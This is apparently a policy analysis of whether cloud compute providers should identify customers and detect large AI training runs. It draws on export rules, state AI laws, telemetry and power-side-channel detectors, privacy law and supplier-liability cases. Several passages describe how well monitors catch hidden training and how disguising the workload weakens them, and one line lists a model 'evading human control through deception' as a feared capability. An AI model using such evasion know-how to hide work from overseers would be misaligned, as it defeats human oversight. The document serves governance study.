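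Even among the largest developers, more capable models don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model from six months earlier.

Some dangerous skills may need very little compute. After Anthropic published examples of software flaws that Mythos Preview had found, the security company AISLE gave the relevant code to eight much smaller models, and all eight spotted the flaw in Anthropic's main example. One of them uses only 3.6 billion weights per token. But AISLE showed the models the right passage, and finding it among millions of lines is a large part of the job, so the result overstates what small models can do unaided.

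The training data matters as well. In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported on several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, all trained with about the same compute. For some versions, they had filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data. Those versions did little better than guessing on questions about the subject but matched the others on general knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach a filtered model the missing material through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and the model still resisted after 300 million tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that much fine-tuning takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which one chip from the 145-day cluster could do in under nine hours. A threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't distinguish filtered models from unfiltered ones, and it would also miss fine-tuning.

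But fine-tuning has limits. In August 2025, OpenAI staff tried to make gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company had published, as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It still fell short of o3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private. So a criminal can't turn a weak general model into a leading one with a small amount of compute, although that can be enough to turn a good model into a specialist. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford described fine-tuning their Evo models, which learn from DNA instead of text, on a family of viruses that infect bacteria. They selected about 300 of the models' new designs for testing, and 16 produced working viruses, which are harmless to people.

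A large amount of compute is therefore a decent reason to ask a customer some questions but a poor reason to refuse service, because many very large runs will be harmless and some small ones will be harmful.

### Companies that make DNA to order

Gene synthesis companies resemble compute providers more than telephone companies do. A customer designs a genetic sequence, and the company's machines turn it into DNA, which living cells can copy. Nearly all orders are for ordinary research, but Canadian scientists showed the danger in 2017 when they revealed they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from about $100,000 worth of mail-order DNA.

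Many of the largest companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed since 2009 to screen their orders. They do it as follows:

1. The company compares the sequence with a database of genes from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
2. It checks that the customer is real and isn't on a government blacklist.
3. If the sequence matches something dangerous, a biologist reviews the order and asks what the customer wants it for.
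4. The company refuses the order if the answer is unsatisfactory, and may tell the authorities.

The database works because DNA sequences are specific. Recent US guidance moved towards checking stretches of only 50 letters. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible stretches of that length, and a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The DNA may still be harmless, because harmless organisms share some genes with dangerous ones, so a biologist has to review the match.

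In practice the screening is patchy. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI is also making the list less reliable. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues used AI tools to redesign toxins so that the sequences no longer looked like the originals, and screening software missed many of them. They reported in October 2025 that, after an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

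At the start of 2026, no federal law required American companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A 2024 Biden administration framework instead told federally funded scientists to order only from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to make screening compulsory. So even in a trade where the worst outcome is a pandemic and the seller reads every order, the severity of the danger had not yet led to a legal duty to screen.

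A compute provider could copy the checks on the customer and the questions about purpose. It could not copy the first step, which leaves few enough orders to investigate. A DNA order describes the product exactly, but a provider can't tell from a developer's text and code what the finished model will be able to do, and there is no list of dangerous weights to compare it with. O'Brien's results suggest that a list of dangerous training texts is possible, but the developer is the one in a position to use it. A compute provider would have to read its customer's data, which it doesn't need to do to run the job, whereas a DNA company must read an order to fill it.

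### What governments have proposed for providers

American governments have nevertheless tried several times to impose duties on compute providers because of the dangers of some models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) had two parts, each based on a different president's executive order.

The first part was customer identification. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect and verify:

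- the customer's name, address and the places from which it would use the service;
- anybody who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it;
- its means of payment and contact details.

The provider would also have had to log the internet addresses the customer connected from and keep its records for at least two years after the account closed. It would have needed written procedures for limiting, refusing or closing accounts when it could not identify a customer. Its foreign resellers would have had to do the same. American customers with only American owners would have been exempt once the provider had confirmed who they were.

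The second part would have given providers 15 days to report foreign customers' large training runs. The U.S. Department of Commerce defined the models of concern by their abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, and it also counted if someone could easily modify it to gain those abilities. No provider could apply that definition before a run, so the department planned to publish "technical conditions" that would settle which models counted, again using compute as a proxy.

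The reporting part was based on Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The identification part was based on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, which remained in place. The department has never put either part into force, so American telephone companies, which must already know their customers under the robocall rules, have a stricter duty to identify them than an American provider renting 20,000 chips to an American developer.

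California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill mainly about developers, went further because it covered domestic customers. When a customer rented enough capacity to train a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, the operator of the cluster would have had to take these steps:

- establish the customer's identity and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
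- log when and from where the customer connected, and keep the records for seven years;
- be able to shut down the customer's training and models promptly.

The bill's definition of a cluster required a speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. The 145-day cluster runs at 2 × 10^19 (20,000 × 10^15), a fifth of that. Its operator would have had no duties under these provisions, even though the cluster can, in under five months, train a model of the size that worried the legislators.

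Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". DeepSeek's R1, released less than four months later, gave his objection some support. But his objection is a reason not to rely on the threshold alone, and does not show that operators should be free to ignore customers above it.

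### Duties through export control

Export control already imposes duties on some providers, and it deals with the uncertainty about a model's abilities in two quite different ways.

A provider's duties can depend on what it knows about the model's purpose. Under BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a provider may need a licence to help train a model if it knows both that the training is for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The duty covers "any 'support'" by an American, so it can reach an engineer who works for a foreign provider. BIS also said it might blacklist foreign companies for such training even if they had broken no rule.

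The rules behind this statement were already in force and still are, but they leave a large gap in a case like the 145-day run. Suppose a Chinese developer truthfully says that it is training a general chatbot. The army may adopt the model two years later, but the provider does not know this during the training.

BIS's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres takes the other approach. It limits computing power for companies based in the listed countries almost regardless of what they are building. BIS justifies this by citing dangers including more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". The one exception is for the recommendation systems used by shops and social media. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several sites because, as Morrison Foerster explains, BIS adds together data centres that are linked to work as one.

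This rule is cruder and probably more workable, since a provider can count chips and find out where a customer is based. But it rests on distrust of certain countries, which matters because the possible harm is severe. It would do nothing about an equally dangerous training run for a developer based in Toronto or Texas.

It also leaves out chips in the United States. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that the governing statute lets the government control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS brings foreign data centres under the statute by treating a change in whom the chips serve as a transfer. If a Beijing company rents chips that never leave Virginia, there is no export or foreign transfer to control.

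The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would give BIS the power to require licences for remote use, but would create no duties by itself. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a US think tank, cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting computing power equal to 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would equal more than thirty clusters like the one in the 145-day example and add about 60 percent to China's supply of advanced AI computing.

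The House and Senate versions differ a great deal. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers any foreign person who uses any item under US export jurisdiction over a network, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is limited to controlled items such as advanced chips, to rented infrastructure, and to users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its powers would expire after ten years. At least one congressman, Michael Baumgartner, seems to have confused the two. He told the House that the bill covered users from those four countries, which describes the Senate version, not the one the House was about to vote on.

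The U.S. Senate and House texts differ slightly in wording, and the difference affects the severity argument. The Senate text requires the Secretary to determine that the use of an item "has demonstrated" a serious risk, for example by training a model that makes biological weapons easier to produce. Read strictly, this requires evidence of harm that a government can't have before a new kind of model exists. The House wording allows the government to act on a forecast, but it has so few other limits that the power could extend to ordinary software.

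According to IAPS, the Senate text also covers companies that rent bare machines but not the same companies when they train on a managed platform. On that reading, providers that did more of the work would face less control, when they should bear more responsibility. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms. It also reads the House version as covering finished models that people use over the internet, which would settle some of the doubts about BIS's June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

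Another bill, Gottheimer's Cloud Security Act, would remove an obstacle to voluntary reporting. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors complain that existing law stops providers from giving customers' records to the government. One sponsor, John Moolenaar, nonetheless said the bill would "require" providers to verify who their users are.

| Measure | Provider's duty | Status |
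|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Never in force |
| California's SB 1047 | Identify customers renting very large capacity, keep records, be able to shut them down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| BIS statement, May 2025 | Get a licence before knowingly supporting training for certain military or weapons uses | Explains rules that are in force |
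| Remote Access Security Act | None until BIS writes rules | Passed the House in January 2026; still awaiting a Senate vote on 30 July 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | None; permits voluntary reporting | Introduced in June 2026 |
| BIS rule on foreign data centres | Investigate customers' ownership; get a licence above the limit | In force since 19 November 2026; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

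Freshfields thought the Remote Access Security Act had a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill.

### Laws that put the main duty on developers

Lawmakers who worry mainly about severity rather than a rival country have mostly chosen to regulate developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model isn't dangerous, and the Commission may apply the same duties to a smaller model that is. Compute therefore serves as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler intended. The rules are weaker for later modifications. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as a developer in its own right only if it uses more than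 a third of the original compute, and the fine-tuning described above used a tiny fraction of that.

Newsom signed California's SB 53 a year after his veto. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and it makes developers report critical incidents within 15 days. It keeps the vetoed bill's 10^26 threshold but drops the duties on cluster operators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Neither law makes a company responsible for a model merely because it rented out the chips.

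This choice makes sense because a developer can test a checkpoint on day 100 and find that it writes working attacks, while the provider sees only that its chips are busy. Identity checks would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI would pass any of them. When the danger comes from a well-meaning developer that misjudges its own model, the useful duties are testing and containment, which the developer has to carry out.

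But these laws depend heavily on developers' honesty. The heaviest duties in both states also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with no sales could raise the $200 million or so that the 145-day run costs, extend it by a day to cross the threshold, and still escape most of the duties. A regulator might never hear of the run, but the provider would have a signed contract for it. The severity argument therefore supports making providers tell a regulator who is behind the few largest runs (in the example, one report about one customer). It gives much less clear support for making them judge which models are dangerous.

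## What can a provider learn without reading its customers' data?

A telephone company doesn't know what its callers talk about, which is one of the five reasons courts have given for protecting carriers. A provider that rents 20,000 chips to a developer for 145 days normally doesn't know what is in the developer's text and code either, because its staff don't open them. But it keeps usage data, which are records about a job that it can collect without reading the content, and these are far more informative than a list of calls.

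### What the provider already has

Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six companies in late 2023 and early 2024. They found that providers gather most usage data for their own purposes, such as billing, catching fraud and maintaining their machines.

| Information | In the 145-day run | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | The developer's name, address, bank account, and the places its staff log in from | Yes, much of it |
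| Billing records | 20,000 chips for 145 days | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power use, and traffic between the machines | To some extent, probably by slowing the work |
| Measurements of each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | To some extent, probably by slowing the work |
| Code, data and settings | The training text and the step size | Providers don't normally collect this |

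Only some providers collect the machine measurements, though all of them could do so with existing tools.

A telephone company has roughly the information in the first two rows, but its version of the second is much less useful. A ten-minute call looks the same in the records whether the speakers are planning a wedding or a robbery. By contrast, a provider that receives a reservation for 20,000 closely linked chips can already rule out most of the things people do with computers.

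The customer's identity, in the first row, is the easiest detail to fake, but the provider can afford to check it. Very few customers rent on this scale, so Heim and colleagues suggest that providers use the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include paying for an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the customer. A telephone company couldn't do that for every subscriber. A provider with a nine-figure contract therefore has little excuse for not knowing who its customer is, and a duty to identify such customers would mostly require it to check details it already asks for.

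### How much computing the customer used

Heim and colleagues call the estimation of a customer's total computation "compute accounting". The simplest method uses only the bill. If the 20,000 chips had run at top speed for the whole 145 days, they would have done:

20,000 × 10^15 × (1.25 × 10^7 seconds) = 2.5 × 10^26 operations

This is the most computation any customer could do with those chips in that time. The true figure depends on utilisation, which the bill doesn't show. It would be 0.75 × 10^26 at 30 percent utilisation and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50 percent, so a provider with only the bill couldn't tell whether the run had crossed the American threshold of 10^26.

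A provider can narrow the range by reading the chips' built-in counters, which record how many instructions they execute, or by estimating activity from the flow of data in and out of a chip's memory. Power use helps a little, but it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Even the counters give only an upper limit on the computation that went into the model, because some operations contribute nothing to it. If a crash forces the developer to repeat a day of training, for example, the counters include that day twice.

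A lawmaker could avoid this difficulty by basing the duty on the ceiling, the most computation a customer could do under its contract. The provider can calculate the ceiling when it signs the contract, before any training, and a customer can't dispute it by arguing about utilisation. The drawback is that some customers who never train a large model would have to fill in a form.

A customer may split its work between providers, leaving each with accurate records of only part of the job. No single provider can fix this weakness in accounting. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total computation, and that they keep records in a common format so that somebody can combine them. The problem resembles tracing a robocall, and it is a reason for providers to report large reservations to one regulator instead of each keeping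 its own file.

### Whether the customer is training a model

Sixty-nine million chip-hours could go to one enormous training run, fifty modest ones, or a service that answers the public's questions with a finished model. Heim and colleagues expect that a provider could recognise a very large run from a combination of signs: tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, regular patterns of data exchange between them, and little traffic between the cluster and the internet. In the 145-day run, 70 terabytes of text arrive at the start and very little afterwards. A public service would send and receive data constantly, and would probably be busier when its users were awake.

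In 2024, the best published programs for recognising types of AI work were right about 95 percent of the time. Heim and colleagues warned that year that a 5 percent error rate might still be far too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also noted that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a small range of machines.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since improved on that figure in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine readings that Nvidia's chips already supply, including power, temperature and how busy the chip is, once a second. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 ran finished models, and the rest were other work such as scientific simulations and rendering. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, catching 98.9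 percent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the other work.

Suppose a provider got the same rates when it checked 1,000 customers, ten of whom were secretly training models. It would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three-quarters of its suspects would be innocent. The published rates apply to 30-second stretches of readings, so a provider could do better by watching a customer for weeks. But watching for longer won't help if the program mistakes the same harmless job for training every time.

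A chip's power use can also be measured from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 unrelated jobs. They distinguished training a model, running one and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models their program had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model's weights, which a chip that only runs a finished model never performs. Memory speed limits this step, so it draws power in a distinctive way.

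A sensor of this kind matters most for bare machines. Rahman and Tajdari assumed the customer controls its own programs but not the operating system. On bare machines the customer controls both, so the provider can't fully trust readings that come through the customer's software and would need to measure power or network traffic from outside the machine.

A provider might be able to detect AI training from a building's total power use, without attaching anything to individual chips. The chips in a large run all compute together and then pause to pool their results, typically about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.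 However, the tests used simulated power data, not measurements from a real data centre, and other loads with a regular cycle can set off the alarm. Each test also covered only five minutes. A day has 288 such periods, so a provider that treated every alarm as meaningful would accuse an innocent customer about three times a day.

All these figures are worse, sometimes much worse, when customers disguise their work. But the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. If that also held for a large cluster, the 145-day run would take about 200 to 470 days, and the developer would have to pay for the extra time.

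### Checking what the customer says

A provider doesn't need to classify an honest developer's workload, because the developer will say that it is training a model. Classification helps check doubtful claims, such as when a customer reserves 20,000 chips and says it is rendering films. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers ask each very large customer to state what it will do, compare the statement with the usage data, and follow up where the two don't match.

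In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a chip's current could be used to check that it was doing the work a customer had declared. He recorded one chip's current during the supposedly declared work, either running a small model or standing idle, and then flagged anything that looked different. The method needed no examples of forbidden work. It caught all 188 episodes of training he hid within the declared work, usually in about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

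One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if it were typical, 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. A provider would have to watch a sample of chips, or act only when many chips raised alarms together. The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left a kind of declared work out of the recordings, the monitor could raise alarms almost constantly. When the recordings included some training, it could miss hidden training with no sign of a problem.

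With error rates like these, a provider can justify asking a customer a question but not cutting it off, since an idle day on this cluster costs $1.44 million. A provider required to report every mismatch would mostly report harmless customers. A sensible duty would let the customer explain before the provider acts, just as a bank asks about an odd payment before it tells the authorities.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and running a model may also become harder to tell apart as the two converge. Developers already have models produce many trial answers and then train on the results, so part of a modern training run is the same work as answering users' questions. This could make a duty that covers only training hard to apply, a problem that a duty based on the size of the reservation would avoid.

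### What the usage data leave out

A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training text, as O'Brien's team did, could have the same bill, power use and network traffic as one that adds all it can find. A provider can learn nothing definite from usage data about the training text, the customer's purpose or what the finished model will be able to do. Those facts determine whether a model is dangerous, and the provider knows about as little of them as a telephone company knows of its customers' conversations.

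A provider could learn some of these things by reading customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues reject this because providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except to keep the cluster working or when the law requires it. Sometimes providers can't look. Lu explains in *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025) that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area of the hardware during processing so that even the provider can't read it. Customers can also encrypt their stored files and keep the keys.

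The same technology might eventually help with oversight. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), it can allow customers to prove particular facts about a job to a provider or regulator without exposing the rest. A developer might show that it had run a certain safety test or had not used a certain dataset. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought the technique still needed proper testing in real data centres. If it works, lawmakers could require developers to supply the proof and providers only to check that they had received it. Until then, providers required to find out what a model is for would have to read private data or guess.

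### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations, and said that its standard terms prohibit such use.

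In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had not opened any of the customer's content. The reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account, in particular the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some for storage and AI.

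The Microsoft case is good evidence that a provider can investigate a customer and act without reading its data, although it concerned storage and AI services rather than a large training run. In Anderson's case, the telephone company's manager could dial a number and hear the recording. Microsoft had ruled out reading its customer's data, but its own records were enough for it to reach a decision.

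The case is much weaker evidence that a provider would notice a problem unaided. The storage records existed before the Guardian's article appeared, but Microsoft opened its review only afterwards. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that some of its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of the company's privacy commitments. A customer using a lot of storage could be keeping intercepted calls, backups or satellite pictures, and the records became useful once somebody outside the company had said what to look for.

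The review also did not establish what the files contained. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* reports that the final findings matched those of September and that nobody had examined the military data. If Microsoft had wrongly accused a customer, that customer would have had trouble disproving the accusation without disclosing its own files.

The case supports a duty to respond to credible complaints more than a duty to monitor customers routinely. A provider could be required to preserve its records when it receives a serious allegation, compare the two, and ask the customer for an explanation. The case also supports asking more questions at the start, when the provider can still decline. Microsoft drew that lesson, and The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that the company is strengthening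 its checks before it signs contracts related to national security.

### Shenzhen University and its intermediary

*Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, Reuters, August 2024) reviewed more than 50 procurement documents from public Chinese databases and found that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought American technology or cloud services that US rules kept from them. One of them, Shenzhen University, had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. The United States had banned exports of both chips to China, but renting them was legal at the time, and Amazon said it complied with all applicable laws.

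The university had bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology, so Amazon's records may have listed Yunda as the customer without mentioning a university. The purchase was also too small for any monitoring scheme aimed at very large training runs to flag. At three dollars per chip-hour, $28,000 buys about 9,300 chip-hours, roughly 1/7,400 of the chip-hours in the 145-day run. Reporters found the purchase because the university had announced it in a public document.

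A larger tender in the same review came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100 chips each, or 4,000 chips. Any provider would notice a reservation of that size. But a company in Hefei won the contract, and Reuters could not find out whose cloud it was using. Two months after the tender, the US government put the university on its export blacklist, partly over quantum technology that could help China's military.

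A provider can have excellent usage data about a job and still be wrong about whom the job is for. A duty to know the customer therefore achieves little unless it extends to resellers, as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal did for foreign resellers, and unless the resellers pass on what they learn. Since the tenders were public, it would be reasonable to expect a provider to search procurement records for its own name periodically, as the reporters did.

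### The privacy objection

Some people would object to all of this on principle, because customers rent computers to get work done and don't expect the owner to monitor them for the government. Lu makes the most careful American version of this objection. She accepts that the government may require providers to report objective figures, such as how much computing a customer used and for how long, but argues that it may not force them to open customers' data.

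The first half of her position comes from telephone law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that it doesn't protect the numbers a person dials, because the caller gives them to the telephone company, which records them for its own business. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Lu reasons that chip-hours and payment details are the same kind of record, but that encrypted data are more like the contents of a locked container. She concedes that no court has settled whether the Constitution protects encrypted data in the cloud.

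The Supreme Court has since limited the doctrine. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it ruled six to three that police carry out a search when they obtain someone's phone location records from a technology company (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's view that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

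Lu's conclusion about usage figures is probably still right, because the number of chips a company rented reveals very little about anyone's private life, whereas a record of where a person's phone has been can reveal a great deal. But after *Chatrie*, a government can't assume that it may freely collect a record just because a company holds it.

Lu's distinction between figures and content is also less clear than it sounds, because physical measurements of a chip can reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier research in which attackers used such measurements to recover a model's design and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. In their own work, Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, while Rahman and Tajdari took one reading a second. A law that let providers gather "usage data" without saying in how much detail could permit what Lu wants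 to prevent.

Customers also have a commercial reason to worry. Detailed readings of Anthropic's training, for example, would be valuable to SpaceXAI, which is both Anthropic's supplier and its competitor. A monitoring law should therefore list the readings a provider may take, keep them coarse, and forbid the provider to use them for anything else.

The second half of Lu's position depends on whether the provider chose to search or the law required it. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, and a private company may examine its own systems as it likes. If a law compels the company to search, however, a court may treat it as the government's agent and apply the constitutional limits. Several appeals courts have held that companies that choose to scan for child sexual abuse material are not government agents, even though the law requires them to report what they find. By this reasoning,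 Microsoft's review raises no constitutional problem, because the company was enforcing its own terms. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would also have been safe, because it required providers to report training runs they knew about but didn't require them to look for any. A law requiring providers to inspect training data would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

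Lu also relies on the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Courts generally allow the government to require businesses to disclose facts that are accurate, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. The date and size of a training run would qualify. A provider's opinion on whether a model could help criminals might not qualify, because it is a judgement about something uncertain.

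Her last argument is that forcing a provider to write software that defeats its own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a killer's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in and the courts never resolved the point. This is the weakest part of her case, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and some scholars put encryption software in the second group. The practical objection is stronger. A vulnerability built for the government would affect every customer, while customers with something to hide could add their own encryption.

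Lu admits that her approach gives regulators less information, which limits what they can do. For the 145-day run, they could receive the developer's identity and owners, the dates, the 20,000 chips, the ceiling of 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and the developer's own account of what it was building. A provider could prepare that report in an afternoon without opening any of the developer's files. To check whether the account was true, a regulator would have to question the developer or get a court order for the data.

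## When is a supplier responsible for what a customer does?

Usage data can show a provider who its customer is and roughly how large a model the customer is training, but not how the customer intends to use it. Sellers of sugar, guns and internet access also know only some things about their buyers. When a buyer commits a wrong, American judges have mostly asked what the supplier knew and whether it did anything to help besides selling its usual product.

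### Sugar and morphine

In the 1930s, distillers around Utica, New York, ran 22 illegal stills and bought some of their sugar, yeast and five-gallon cans from local dealers. Prosecutors charged 68 people with conspiring to break the tax laws, and a jury convicted 21, including five of the dealers. At least one of the five, a grocer named Alberico, had a fair idea of what his customer did. He refused to sell to a distiller on credit, telling him, "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky."

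An appeals court threw out the dealers' convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. The government conceded that knowingly selling sugar to an illegal distiller did not prove an agreement between seller and buyer, but argued that the dealers had joined an agreement among the distillers. The justices ruled that nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing it exists.

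In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo. One of its customers was John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, more than 170 times as much morphine per year as the average doctor needed, and resold them to addicts and dealers.

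The company had encouraged him to buy in bulk. It offered half-price deals and lots of up to 5,000 tablets, when many competitors listed no more than 100. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source. It stopped offering lots of 5,000 but kept lots of 1,000. When Tate ordered slightly more than 1,000 tablets on one form, the company told him to put the extra on another form, and attached a red sticker recommending that he think ahead and use the discounts.

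The cases differed in two ways. Morphine was a restricted drug with a small legal market, so Tate's orders made it plain that he was dealing illegally, while similar orders for sugar would have proved little about the buyer. The justices drew the same contrast between hunting rifles and machine guns, whose usual private buyers were gangsters. Direct Sales had also promoted the illegal trade and had a "stake in the venture", because it knew that its profits from Tate depended on his crimes. The justices allowed that even a morphine seller who kept supplying a buyer he knew to be a criminal might not be guilty of conspiracy if he did not stimulate the purchases.

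Computing power is mostly like sugar. The size of Tate's orders was evidence against him, but a harmless model can take as many chips as a harmful one, so a reservation for 20,000 chips is not evidence of a crime. Export controls have made some computing power more like morphine. A foreign data centre now needs a licence to supply large amounts of it to a company based in China, and if a customer there split its order among several shell companies, the operator would have much stronger grounds for suspicion.

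Direct Sales also argued that its whole duty was to obtain a signed order form for each sale. The justices rejected this because it would let a wholesaler agree in writing to supply a criminal as long as the criminal filled in the forms. A compute provider that collected its customer's identity documents but ignored everything else it learned would have the same weak defence.

### Services open to everyone

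In January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, and ISIS claimed responsibility. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives the attackers substantial help. ISIS had used the platforms to recruit members and raise money, and the platforms' algorithms had recommended its posts.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that the defendant must take some active step, intending to help the offence succeed. Courts weigh the defendant's knowledge and its help together, so weak evidence of one calls for strong evidence of the other. The companies knew generally that ISIS was using their services, and they treated it like any other user. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds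 Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the justices saw the complaint as mainly about a failure to stop ISIS and were reluctant to impose liability for "mere passive nonfeasance".

The justices also compared the platforms to mobile phones and email, which criminals use too, and said that people do not generally blame phone companies for serving the public. This comparison extends the carriage analogy to companies that do much more than a carrier, including storing, sorting and recommending content. But the justices left an exception for a supplier that provides a routine service in an unusual way, or whose goods are so dangerous that selling them to terrorists would itself be help, and cited Direct Sales as the example.

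Lawyers disagreed about how far the decision reached. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called it narrow in important respects in a short concurring opinion, reproduced by the law firm Akerman. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, thought it might define aiding and abetting wherever a statute leaves the term undefined. In 2025 the Court applied the same principles to guns, which favors the broader reading. Mexico had sued American manufacturers, including Smith & Wesson, over weapons that reached drug cartels. The justices accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling illegally. But the manufacturers sold to dealers only through distributors, and Mexico could not point to particular criminal sales or show that the manufacturers knew which dealers were responsible.

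A provider that rents chips through resellers is in a position similar to that of the gun makers. The 145-day contract is different because it is a single identifiable transaction with no intermediary. If a court decided that the run was wrongful, the plaintiff would already have the specific facts Mexico lacked and would only need to prove what the provider knew and intended.

### The Cox decision

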